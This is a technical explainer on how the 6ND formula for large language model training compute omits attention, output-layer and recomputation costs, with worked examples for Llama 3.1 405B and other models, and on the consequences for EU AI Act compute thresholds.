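# What the 6ND estimate of AI training compute leaves out

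## What is the 6ND rule and where does it come from?

The 6ND rule is a formula for estimating the computation used to train a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. It multiplies six by the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens the model processes during training (D). The result is in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The rule is popular partly because it needs only these two numbers, and developers of open models often publish both.

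The rule also leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the training sequences. Depending on how the user defines N, it can leave out the model's output layer. It also does not count the extra computation when training software recalculates activations (intermediate results) to save memory.

These omissions can matter legally because some duties start at fixed FLOP totals. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists two such totals for the EU's AI Act. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model presumptively counts as a general-purpose AI model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has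 been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. An error of 10% or 20% in the estimate can change which duties apply only if the model is close to one of these totals.

### Basic terms

A FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training consists almost entirely of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, over and over. Each multiplication and addition together count as two FLOP. Some software that measures FLOP counts the pair as one, as the research group Epoch AI warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so two counts of the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

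Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token in Meta's Llama 3 models covers 3.94 characters of English on average. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, most of them in large matrices, and training sets their values over many rounds. In each round, the forward pass turns a batch of tokens into predictions of the token that follows each one. The backward pass starts from the error in those predictions and works back through the model to calculate each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. The training software then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.

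Most language models are transformers, which have five parts that matter for counting operations. The embedding is a table with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up the matching row, which is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. A lookup uses no arithmetic, so it adds no FLOP.

The vector then passes through a stack of L layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. Attention uses four matrices, called the attention projections. Three of them turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. In the next step, the attention comparison, the model multiplies a token's query by the keys of other tokens in the sequence to get a weight for each of them, then adds up their values in proportion to the weights. The fourth projection turns the result back into a vector of width d. The comparison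 uses no parameters, because it operates only on numbers that the projections have produced.

The layer ends with a feed-forward block, which applies two or three large matrices to each token separately. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies each token's final vector by one more matrix to produce a score for every vocabulary entry.

Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Based on Meta's published dimensions, its feed-forward blocks hold about 330 billion of its 405 billion parameters, and its attention projections hold about 72 billion. The remaining few billion are in the embedding and the output layer.

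### Why each parameter costs six operations

The factor 6 comes from the arithmetic of multiplying by a matrix. A small example is the matrix with rows (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 2), which has six parameters. The previous layer supplies the input vector (2, 1, 3) for one token.

In the forward pass, the matrix produces two outputs, 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×3 = 4 and 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 13. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, if we count adding the first product in each row to zero. The six parameters therefore require 12 FLOP, or two per parameter.

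In the backward pass, suppose that the software has already worked out how the error responds to these two outputs, and that the rates are 0.5 and −1. It now needs two results from this matrix:

- The gradient for the weights. The software multiplies each rate by each input. For the parameter in the first row and first column this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and for the one in the second row and third column −1 × 3 = −3. It then adds each gradient to a total over all the tokens in the batch. That makes six multiplications and six additions, again 12 FLOP.
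- The gradient for the inputs. The software needs this in order to continue into the layer before. For the first input it is 1×0.5 + 3×(−1) = −2.5. Every parameter again takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this also costs 12 FLOP.

The total is 36 FLOP for six parameters and one token, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives the same figure for a matrix of any size. The forward pass has one matrix product and the backward pass has two, and each product takes two FLOP per parameter per token.

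Some steps do not fit the pattern exactly. The first layer of a network has no layer before it, so it needs no gradient for its inputs, and Epoch AI estimates that its backward pass takes as much computation as one forward pass instead of two. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but it happens once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. Neither changes the total much for a large model.

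Researchers used the factor of six before anyone applied it to parameter counts. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the growth in computing power used for AI, took the number of multiply-add pairs in a forward pass, doubled it to get FLOP, and tripled that to include the backward pass. For one image-recognition network this meant 11.4 billion pairs × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 passes over the data, or about 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. An image network of this type applies the same parameters to many patches of a picture, so researchers have to count the pairs layer by layer. A transformer applies each matrix once per token, so the number of pairs per token is roughly the number of parameters.

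### How Kaplan and colleagues defined the estimate

The shortcut came into general use through *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which studied the regular patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as the model, its training data and its computation grow. The paper gives the estimate as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the batch size and S is the number of training steps, so B times S is the number of tokens processed.

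The D in 6ND is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats, so it is often larger than the dataset. Unless they noted otherwise, Kaplan and colleagues trained their models for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens. Their dataset had about 23 billion, so the models processed the same text several times. Their paper, however, uses D for the size of the dataset.

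Kaplan and colleagues defined N as the number of parameters without the vocabulary and positional embeddings. They excluded the embeddings because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. With the embeddings included, a model's performance seemed to depend strongly on its number of layers as well as its size. They also left the output layer's operations out of the total operation count, which they labelled "non-embedding", although they listed them in their table of operations.

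*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also includes the attention comparison in its formula for the forward pass, as a term that grows with the sequence length. It drops this term from the training estimate because it mainly studies models that are wide relative to their 1,024-token sequences, and the term is small for such models.

These choices were sensible for a study of trends across models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, because a modest error in one estimate hardly moves a point on a graph covering that range. Kaplan and colleagues did not design the estimate for comparing a single model with a fixed legal threshold.

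### A worked example and the fuller formula

Llama 3 shows how the rule works in practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest model:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25, as the computation used for pre-training, which suggests that it used the 6ND rule or something very close to it. However, the 405 billion is the total number of parameters, a broader count than the N that Kaplan and colleagues defined.

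A fuller formula keeps the terms that they dropped. For each training token it reads:

FLOP ≈ 6 × core parameters + 12·L·A·T + 6·d·V

The table shows where each term comes from, following the derivation in How To Scale Your Model. Core parameters are all the parameters except the embedding and the output layer. A is the total head width, which is the number of attention heads multiplied by the size of each, and it often equals d. F is the inner width of the feed-forward block, which here has three matrices. T is the training sequence length, the number of tokens the model processes together in one example, and V is the vocabulary size.

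| Part of the model | Parameters | Training FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | d·V | about 0 |
| Attention projections, per layer | 4·d·A | 24·d·A |
| Attention comparison, per layer | none | 12·A·T |
| Feed-forward block, per layer | 3·d·F | 18·d·F |
| Output layer | d·V | 6·d·V |

In every row with a matrix multiplication, the cost is six times the number of parameters. The attention comparison breaks the pattern because it has a cost but no parameters, and no choice of N can therefore capture it properly. The figure of 12·A·T covers every pair of tokens in the sequence. (The summary table at the end of the textbook chapter prints 12·d·V for the output layer, but the chapter's own derivation gives 6·d·V.)

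*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, already uses this three-term version to estimate the training computation of its language models, setting A equal to d.

Activation recomputation has to be added separately because it depends on how engineers run the training, while the formula depends only on the model and its sequences. In the small matrix example above, the gradient for the weights requires the input vector (2, 1, 3), which the forward pass produced earlier. The training software can keep that vector in memory until the backward pass needs it, or discard it and compute it again, which saves memory but uses extra FLOP.

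### Who uses the rule now

Epoch AI maintains a widely used database of AI models. Its description of its methods, *Estimation*, calls the rule the "commonly-used heuristic" for transformer language models. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from chips and running time, because working from chips usually requires guessing how fully the developer used them. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the blocks in use, so N means active parameters.

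The European Commission (2025) includes the rule in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, as an approximation for "some dense large language models". It writes the formula as 6·P·D and defines P as the total number of parameters. It cites Kaplan and colleagues, although their N excluded the embeddings. One worked example is an unnamed model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gets the same result from the same inputs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

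The rule is still a standard starting point in scaling research. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to both pre-training and fine-tuning. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted but does not use it for its experimental model, because one module runs only once per chunk of tokens and a parameter count would overstate the compute required.

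Researchers also disagree about which parameters N includes. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) add the output layer to Kaplan's count when they calculate computation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports results under three definitions of N: one excludes the embedding and output matrices, one excludes only the embedding matrix, and one includes both. The choice matters a great deal for its models, which are so small that the two matrices make up 15% to 67% of all parameters.

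The attention comparison gets less notice, even in work on long sequences. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of Meta's Llama 2 models that had received extra training on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. It estimated computation as 6ND, with Kaplan's definition of N. For the smaller model, extra training at the longest length added 3.4 billion tokens to the original 2 trillion and raised the estimate by less than 0.2%. The formula assigns the same computation to a token in a sequence of 128,000 as to a token in a sequence of 4,000.

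## How many operations does attention add as sequences get longer?

A token in a long sequence takes more computation than a token in a short one, because the model compares it with more tokens. The fuller formula accounts for this with the attention term, 12·L·A·T FLOP per training token, although some authors use half that figure. How much the term matters depends mostly on how the training sequence length T compares with the model's width d.

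### Deriving the attention term

Attention divides its work among several heads. Each head runs its own comparison on a short section of the query, key and value vectors, and the sections of each vector contain A numbers in total. The number of operations is the same as for one head of size A, so an example needs only one small head.

Take a sequence of three tokens and a head of size 2. The last token has the query (1, 2), and the keys of the three tokens are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). Two steps cost a significant number of FLOP:

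- Query-key comparison. The model multiplies the query by each key, which gives the scores 1×2 + 2×0 = 2, 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 and 1×0 + 2×3 = 6. Each score takes two multiplications and two additions, if we again count adding the first product to zero. Three scores cost 12 FLOP. In general, a query meets T keys of A numbers each, which costs 2·A·T.
- Weighted sum over the values. After a scaling step, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, here about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. With the values (1, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 2), the sum is about (3.65, 1.90). This costs another 12 FLOP, or 2·A·T in general.

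The forward pass therefore costs 4·A·T per token in each layer.

The backward pass costs twice as much again, as it does for a matrix of parameters. The query-key comparison has no weights of its own, but it has two inputs, the queries and the keys, and both came out of projections that the software still has to train. The software therefore needs a gradient for each, and each costs as much as the forward step. The weighted sum also has two inputs, the attention weights and the values. Training triples the cost of both steps:

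3 × 2·A·T + 3 × 2·A·T = 12·A·T FLOP per token and layer

Over all layers this is 12·L·A·T, the same result as in How To Scale Your Model.

The derivation ignores the softmax, which needs few operations by comparison. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 2.5 FLOP per head for each token in the sequence. A head of size 128 needs at least a hundred times as many for the two main steps. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on building training software with AI, likewise treats normalisation, activation functions and the parameter update as negligible. It replaces 6ND with a count of each operation, partly because 6ND omits attention.

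The number of attention operations per token grows in proportion to the sequence length T, so the number per sequence grows with T squared. If a developer doubles the sequence length and trains on the same number of tokens, there are half as many sequences but each needs four times as many attention operations, so the total for the run doubles. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gave this growth as its reason for leaving long sequences until the final stages of pre-training.

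### Full count and causal count

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so during training a causal mask sets the attention weight of every later token to zero. The first token in a sequence attends only to itself, the second attends to two tokens, and the last attends to all T. Each token therefore attends to (T+1)/2 tokens on average, or about T/2 when the sequence has thousands of tokens.

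The full count includes all T comparisons for each token, even those that the mask cancels, and gives 12·L·A·T operations per token. The causal count includes only the comparisons that affect the result and gives 6·L·A·T.

*How To Scale Your Model* uses the full count, as does *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on NVIDIA's training software. The 2021 paper counts 2·A·T operations in the forward pass for the comparison and another 2·A·T for the values.

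Kaplan and colleagues count only 2·A·T for both steps together. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this is the count for an efficient causal calculation, which they use themselves because it "more closely reflects best practice". Kaplan's table does not explain the figure and has only one row for the operation, labelled "Attention: Mask". Counting all pairs of tokens but omitting the weighted sum would give the same number.

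The definition of a FLOP can change the count by another factor of two. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on a language model that edits its own text, uses the causal count and also treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Its forward-pass count for attention is A·T per token, a quarter of what Narayanan and colleagues would give for the same model. The definition of a FLOP changes the 6ND figure by the same factor, so it does not affect the omission ratio, but the choice between full and causal counts does.

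DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that each chip in a training run performed 432 trillion operations per second by the full count and 385 trillion by the causal count, for the same work. The difference of 47 trillion is the half of the comparison that the mask cancels, so the whole attention term must be about 94 trillion operations in the full count, or 22%, and 47 trillion in the causal count, or 12%.

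Many efficiency figures are reported with only one operation count. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) calculates chip utilization using 6N + 12·L·A·T operations per token. This is the full count, although all the runs in the paper's main comparison used FlashAttention-2, which can take advantage of the causal mask. Working backwards from such a percentage to a total for the training run gives a higher figure than starting from the causal count.

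### What attention software skips

The causal count is realistic only if the software skips the cancelled comparisons. If it calculates all the scores and then discards half of them, the chips perform the full number of operations.

Current software mostly avoids computing scores that the mask cancels. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes one program that does this. The scores of a sequence form a square table with one row for each query and one column for each key. The program divides this table into blocks, works out in advance which blocks the mask cancels completely, and skips them. Where the mask cancels only part of a block, the program applies the mask score by score.

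The partly cancelled blocks lie along the diagonal, so they make up a small share of the table. With 8,192 tokens and blocks of 128 by 128, the table has 64 blocks on each side. The program has to process 2,080 of the 4,096 blocks, or 50.8% of the table instead of exactly half. The causal count is therefore slightly too low for software of this kind, by less than 2% of the attention term in this example.

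Running times support the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Vision-LSTM* (2024), a paper on image models, justifies its causal count by noting that FlashAttention-2 runs about 1.7 times faster with a causal mask than without one. Halving the operations would double the speed if nothing else took time. But moving data also takes time, so a speed-up of 1.7 does not mean that the causal version performs more than half of the operations.

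The causal count is therefore the better estimate for a language model trained with this kind of software. The full count is an upper limit that would be correct for software that calculates the whole table before applying the mask. Neither count includes the scores that attention software recalculates in the backward pass to save memory. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026), which proposes a form of attention that needs less computation, includes them in its formula for ordinary causal attention, which comes to about 7·A·T per token and layer instead of 6·A·T.

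### Several documents in one sequence

Most documents are not exactly as long as the training sequence, so developers often pack several into one sequence. Without a document mask, a token also attends to earlier tokens from unrelated documents. The mask cancels every comparison between tokens from different documents.

A document mask shortens the length that matters for the attention term. If a sequence holds k documents of equal length, each token can see at most T/k tokens, and the attention term falls to 1/k of its previous size. For documents of unequal length, the value to use in place of T is

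effective length = sum of the squared document lengths ÷ total tokens

For example, a sequence of 8,192 tokens might contain one document of 4,096 tokens and four of 1,024. The squares of the document lengths add up to about 21 million, and dividing by 8,192 gives an effective length of 2,560. The attention term is then 31% of its value at the nominal sequence length. The ordinary average of the five document lengths, 1,638 tokens, would be too low, because long documents contain more tokens and each of those tokens attends to more tokens.

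The saving occurs only if the software skips the cancelled blocks, and document masks are harder to handle than causal masks because their pattern changes from one sequence to the next. Dong and colleagues built their program partly for such cases. The newer tool *CompileMask* (2026) generates software for a given mask, and its forward pass runs up to 3.33 times as fast as theirs. It uses, in part, a quicker way to check whether the mask allows a comparison. The check uses integer operations, which are not FLOP, so a faster program does not necessarily perform fewer FLOP.

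Packing affects the attention term most in models whose nominal sequence length far exceeds the length of their typical document. Sequence length alone gives only an upper limit on this term, unless the developer trained without a document mask.

### The size of the term relative to 6ND

The omission ratio is the attention term divided by the 6ND figure. Both are proportional to the number of layers and tokens, so those factors cancel and only the shape of one layer matters. The table assumes that A equals d and N contains only core parameters. The attention projections have 4d² parameters per layer in both designs.

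| Feed-forward block | Parameters per layer | 6ND per token and layer | Ratio, full count | Ratio, causal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: two matrices, inner width 4d | 4d² + 8d² = 12d² | 72d² | 12dT ÷ 72d² = T/6d | T/12d |
| Gated design: three matrices, inner width 4d | 4d² + 12d² = 16d² | 96d² | 12dT ÷ 96d² = T/8d | T/16d |

In the gated design, two matrices process the input separately, and the model multiplies their results together before applying the third. The extra matrix adds parameters, which makes 6ND larger and the share it omits smaller.

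The formula for the older design, T/6d, closely matches the result for a real model. Hagemann and colleagues work through a Megatron-LM model with 18.4 billion parameters, 40 layers, a width of 6,144 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its attention term is 12 × 40 × 6,144 × 2,048, or about 6 billion FLOP per token, which is 5.5% of the roughly 110 billion given by 6N. T/6d gives 5.6%.

Developers who adopt the gated design often make the block narrower to keep the number of parameters the same. Busbridge and colleagues use an inner width of 8d/3. The block's three matrices then have 8d² parameters in total, as in the older design, so the ratio goes back to T/6d. The formula T/8d therefore applies only to gated models that keep an inner width of 4d.

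The next table shows the training sequence length, in tokens to the nearest hundred, at which the ratio reaches 5%, 30% and 100% in a gated model with that inner width. The European Commission's guidelines accept an error of 30% in estimates of training compute, and at 100% the true figure is twice the 6ND figure. The three widths are those of the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

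| Width d | Count | 5% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | full | 1,600 | 9,800 | 32,800 |
| 4,096 | causal | 3,300 | 19,700 | 65,500 |
| 8,192 | full | 3,300 | 19,700 | 65,500 |
| 8,192 | causal | 6,600 | 39,300 | 131,100 |
| 16,384 | full | 6,600 | 39,300 | 131,100 |
| 16,384 | causal | 13,100 | 78,600 | 262,100 |

Every length in the table is a quarter shorter for the older design or for a gated block with an inner width of 8d/3.

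Wide models can use much longer sequences before the omission becomes noticeable. How To Scale Your Model concludes that attention is not a major obstacle to training large models on long sequences, and that it dominates only when T > 8d, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. That threshold is sensible for an engineer who wants to know where most of the computation goes, but too lenient for someone checking an estimate, since the attention term already reaches 30% of the 6ND figure at less than a third of that length.

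Leaving out attention affects the estimate for small models even at ordinary sequence lengths. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 103 million to 12.6 billion parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens and compared 2N, the forward-pass third of 6N, with a more detailed formula. The 2N estimate was 40% below the detailed count for the smallest model, which has a width of 1,024, and 7% below it for the largest, which has a width of 5,120. Attention makes up about half of the gap for the smallest model and more than 80% for the largest, and the output layer makes up nearly all of the rest. When they added both terms, using the causal count for attention, the error was below 0.4% for every model. These errors are relative to the detailed formula, not to a measurement of the operations the chips performed.

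### Kaplan's condition

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the attention term can be left out when the width d is much greater than T/12, where T is the sequence length. The 12 comes from the older design under the causal count, where the omission ratio is T/(12d). If d equals T/12, the ratio is 100%.

The paper first states that the attention term is a relatively small fraction of the total when d is greater than T/12, and then that the study mainly covers models for which d is much greater than T/12. Only the second condition ensures that the term is small, because a model with d slightly above T/12 has an attention term nearly as large as the whole 6ND estimate. To keep the term below 5% of that estimate, the width has to be at least 1.67 times the sequence length.

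With sequences of 1,024 tokens, that means a width of about 1,700. Some of Kaplan's models were narrower. The ratio was about 2% for a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, 11% for one with 207 layers and a width of 768, and 67% for one with 2 layers and a width of 128.

The condition is harder to meet now because training sequences have grown much faster than widths. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384, nearly four times that of Kaplan's 6-layer model, but its longest training sequences had 131,072 tokens, 128 times as many as Kaplan's. For these sequences T/12 is about 10,900, so the model meets the weaker version of the condition, but its attention term is still about two thirds of the 6ND figure for each token, even by the causal count.

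### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested the 6ND rule on Llama 3.1 405B, the released version of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 paper. It assumed that about 95% of the model's training was on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and about 5% on sequences of 131,000. The 6ND rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. The study describes the difference as about 6% and recommends the simple rule for most cases.

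Meta's figures make it possible to repeat the calculation. The model has 126 layers and 128 attention heads of size 128, so A is 16,384, the same as the width. By the full count, the attention term per token is

12 × 126 × 16,384 × T ≈ 24.8 million × T FLOP

The 6ND rule assigns 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion FLOP, to each token. The attention term compares with this as follows:

- At 8,192 tokens it is 203 billion FLOP, or 8.4% of 6N. The causal count gives 4.2%.
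- At 131,072 tokens it is 3.25 trillion FLOP, or 134% of 6N. The causal count gives 67%.

The ratio grows linearly with T, so we can weight these percentages by the share of tokens at each length. By the full count, 0.95 × 8.4% + 0.05 × 134% is 14.6%, which raises the total to 4.35 × 10^25 FLOP. By the causal count, the ratio is 7.3% and the total is 4.07 × 10^25, so the JRC figure of 4.06 × 10^25 matches the causal count. For training mainly on very long sequences, Erben and colleagues refer readers to the formulas of Narayanan and colleagues, which use the full count. Applying those formulas to this model gives an omission twice as large as the study's, even without their allowance for activation recomputation.

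Nearly half of the attention term comes from the 5% of tokens in the longest sequences, so the result depends heavily on that share. Meta reports that the long-context stage used about 800 billion tokens, or 5.1% of 15.6 trillion, which agrees with the JRC study. However, Meta raised the sequence length in six steps during this stage, starting from 8,192 tokens, rather than training at 131,072 throughout. The table shows how much this could change the estimate. The middle row assumes that Meta divided the tokens evenly among six lengths that increase by a constant factor, which gives an average length of about 49,000 tokens.

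| Length of sequences in the long-context stage | Full count | Causal count |
|---|---|---|
| All at 8,192 (lower limit) | 8.4%, 4.11 × 10^25 | 4.2%, 3.95 × 10^25 |
| Evenly divided among six lengths | 10.5%, 4.19 × 10^25 | 5.2%, 3.99 × 10^25 |
| All at 131,072 (JRC assumption) | 14.6%, 4.35 × 10^25 | 7.3%, 4.07 × 10^25 |

The causal figure for this model is therefore probably closer to 5% than to 7%, and it may be even lower because Meta used a document mask. Meta says the mask can give some chips more work than others, which suggests that its software skipped some of the cancelled comparisons.

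The 8.4% calculated above for 8,192 tokens is also higher than the 6.3% that the formula for a gated block, T/8d, gives by the full count. One reason is that the inner width of the feed-forward block is 3.25d instead of 4d. The other is that the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. This makes the key and value projections smaller, but each query head still compares its queries with all the keys, so the attention term stays the same while N falls. Together, the two changes reduce the parameters per layer from 16d² to about 11.9d², and the ratio becomes roughly T/6d.

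*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates the operations the same model needs to process an input of one million tokens, including only the forward pass and using the causal count. The operations that depend on parameters come to 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP and the total is 4.9 × 10^18, so attention takes about five times as many operations as everything else. Training would triple both parts and leave the ratio unchanged.

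The number of tokens is also uncertain. Meta describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context window of 8,000, followed by a long-context stage, but does not make clear whether the 15.6 trillion includes that stage's 800 billion tokens. If it doesn't, the 6ND figure rises by 5%, about as much as the whole attention term adds by the causal count, to 3.99 × 10^25. If all 800 billion were also in sequences of 131,072 tokens, the total including attention would be about 4.3 × 10^25. All these estimates are roughly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of formula does not affect how the law classifies this model.

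## What do the embedding and output layers add?

The output layer takes 6·d·V FLOP per training token, whatever the sequence length. The 6ND estimate may include this compute, omit it or count it twice, depending on which parameters the user puts in N. This choice changes the estimate by less than 1% for the largest dense models, but by more than 10% for small models and for some mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion parameters.

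### A lookup and a full matrix product

The embedding and the output layer both have V rows of d numbers, but the embedding step only copies one row per token. Kaplan and colleagues count 4·d operations per token for this step in the forward pass, or about 17,000 for their 6-layer model with a width of 4,288. In the backward pass, the software only has to add a gradient to that one row.

The model then multiplies the token's final vector by all V rows of the output matrix. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, this takes the same model about 431 million operations, 25,000 times as many as the embedding step. Training triples this count, as it does for any other matrix, which gives the 6·d·V term in the fuller formula.

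The embedding and output layers together add 6·d·V operations, because the embedding involves no matrix multiplication. The summary table of How To Scale Your Model has 12·d·V instead, possibly from counting both the embedding and output matrices. Together they have 2·d·V parameters in the textbook's exercises, and six operations for each parameter would make 12·d·V.

### Which parameters N includes

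Some models use one table for both the embedding and output layers, and others store two separate tables. The number of operations is the same in both cases. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes that separate tables add trainable parameters to its models without increasing the computation needed to train them.

Three definitions of N are in use. In the table, C stands for the core parameters and O for the d·V parameters of one vocabulary matrix. Ignoring attention, the correct value of N is C + O.

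| Definition of N | With a shared table | With separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| Core parameters | C, too low | C, too low |
| Core parameters and output layer | C + O, correct | C + O, correct |
| All parameters | C + O, correct | C + 2O, too high |

Kaplan and colleagues used the first definition, although the total would have been better for counting operations because their models had a single shared table. OpenAI uses the second for the "active" parameters of its open models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, uses the third, the total, even for its active parameters, so its count includes 2·d·V. The European Commission's guidelines also use the total.

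When the tables are separate, the first and third definitions are wrong by the same amount, O ÷ (C + O), in opposite directions. For example, according to the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the open model Kaiyuan-2B started from the design of Qwen3-1.7B and separated the tables to reduce communication between chips. The model has 1.4 billion core parameters and 0.6 billion in the two tables. Only 1.7 billion of these take part in matrix products, so counting core parameters gives an estimate 18% too low and counting all 2 billion gives one 18% too high.

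The European Commission's worked example comes to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If that model's developer had stored two tables, as the Kaiyuan team did, the formula would have given 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, even though training would have involved the same arithmetic. For a model with Kaiyuan's dimensions, the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to 8.3 trillion training tokens if N is the total parameter count, 9.8 trillion if it is the correct count and 11.9 trillion if it is the core count.

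The differences are much larger in the tiny models researchers use for experiments. The smallest model in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* has 11 million core parameters and two tables of 19 million each. The three definitions give 11, 30 and 49 million, so the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest.

### How the share falls with size

The ratio of output-layer parameters to core parameters is d·V ÷ C. In a dense model with the gated feed-forward block described above, C is about 16·L·d², so the ratio is V ÷ (16·L·d). For the older design, it is V ÷ (12·L·d). If a developer makes a model ten times larger by increasing depth and width in the same proportion, while keeping the vocabulary the same, the ratio falls by a factor of about 4.6.

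How much the output layer adds depends on a model's depth as well as its size. Kaplan's 6-layer model and 207-layer model, the latter with a width of 768, both have between 1.3 and 1.5 billion core parameters. The output layer adds 16% to the shallow model and 2.6% to the deep one. The attention term adds 2% to the shallow model and 11% to the deep one, so the core count alone is inaccurate for both.

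In mixture-of-experts models, the relevant size is the number of active parameters, because every token goes through the whole output layer. Three recent reports give enough detail to work out the ratio:

- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model with 31.7 billion parameters for Indian languages. The 2026 report gives 3.31 billion active parameters without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it. One table therefore has 0.44 billion parameters, and subtracting the output layer from the first figure leaves 2.88 billion active core parameters.
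- OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 1.16 billion parameters for the two tables together and 5.13 billion active parameters for the larger model, including the output layer but not the embedding.
- DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and widths of 4,096 for the Flash version and 7,168 for the Pro version.

The next table compares these models with Kaiyuan-2B and the largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek, it assumes that the published number of active parameters includes the output layer, but this assumption hardly affects the result.

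| Model | All parameters | Active core parameters | Output layer | Output layer ÷ active core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyuan-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.3 billion | 21% |
| Indic model | 31.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 0.44 billion | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4.6 billion | 0.58 billion | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 12.5 billion | 0.52 billion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 0.92 billion | 2% |
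| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 402 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.5% |

The ratio falls by a factor of about 40 from Kaiyuan-2B to Llama 3.1 405B, the two dense models, which is close to what the rule for proportional growth predicts. In the mixture-of-experts models, the ratio does not follow total size. gpt-oss-120b has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Kaiyuan-2B, but its output layer is still 13% of the active core.

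The output layer's share of the active core also depends on vocabulary size. Adding 32,000 entries to the Indic model's vocabulary of about 131,000 raised that share from 12% to 15%.

### Multi-token prediction heads

Many developers now train their models to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. The extra predictions improve the model, and the added parts can speed up text generation by drafting tokens that the main model then checks.

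Each additional prediction needs its own head. In DeepSeek's design, the head works in three steps:

1. It joins the main model's final vector for a token to the embedding of the next token, and one matrix reduces the 2·d numbers to d. *Virtual Width Networks* (2025) describes this step and replaces the matrix with a cheaper one for its very wide models.
2. The result passes through one more transformer layer.
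3. The output layer turns the vector into scores for the token after next.

The third step normally uses the main model's output matrix. The parameter count includes this matrix once, but the model multiplies by it once for the main prediction and again for each head. Each head therefore adds 6·d·V FLOP per token, plus 12·d² for the joining matrix and the FLOP for the extra layer.

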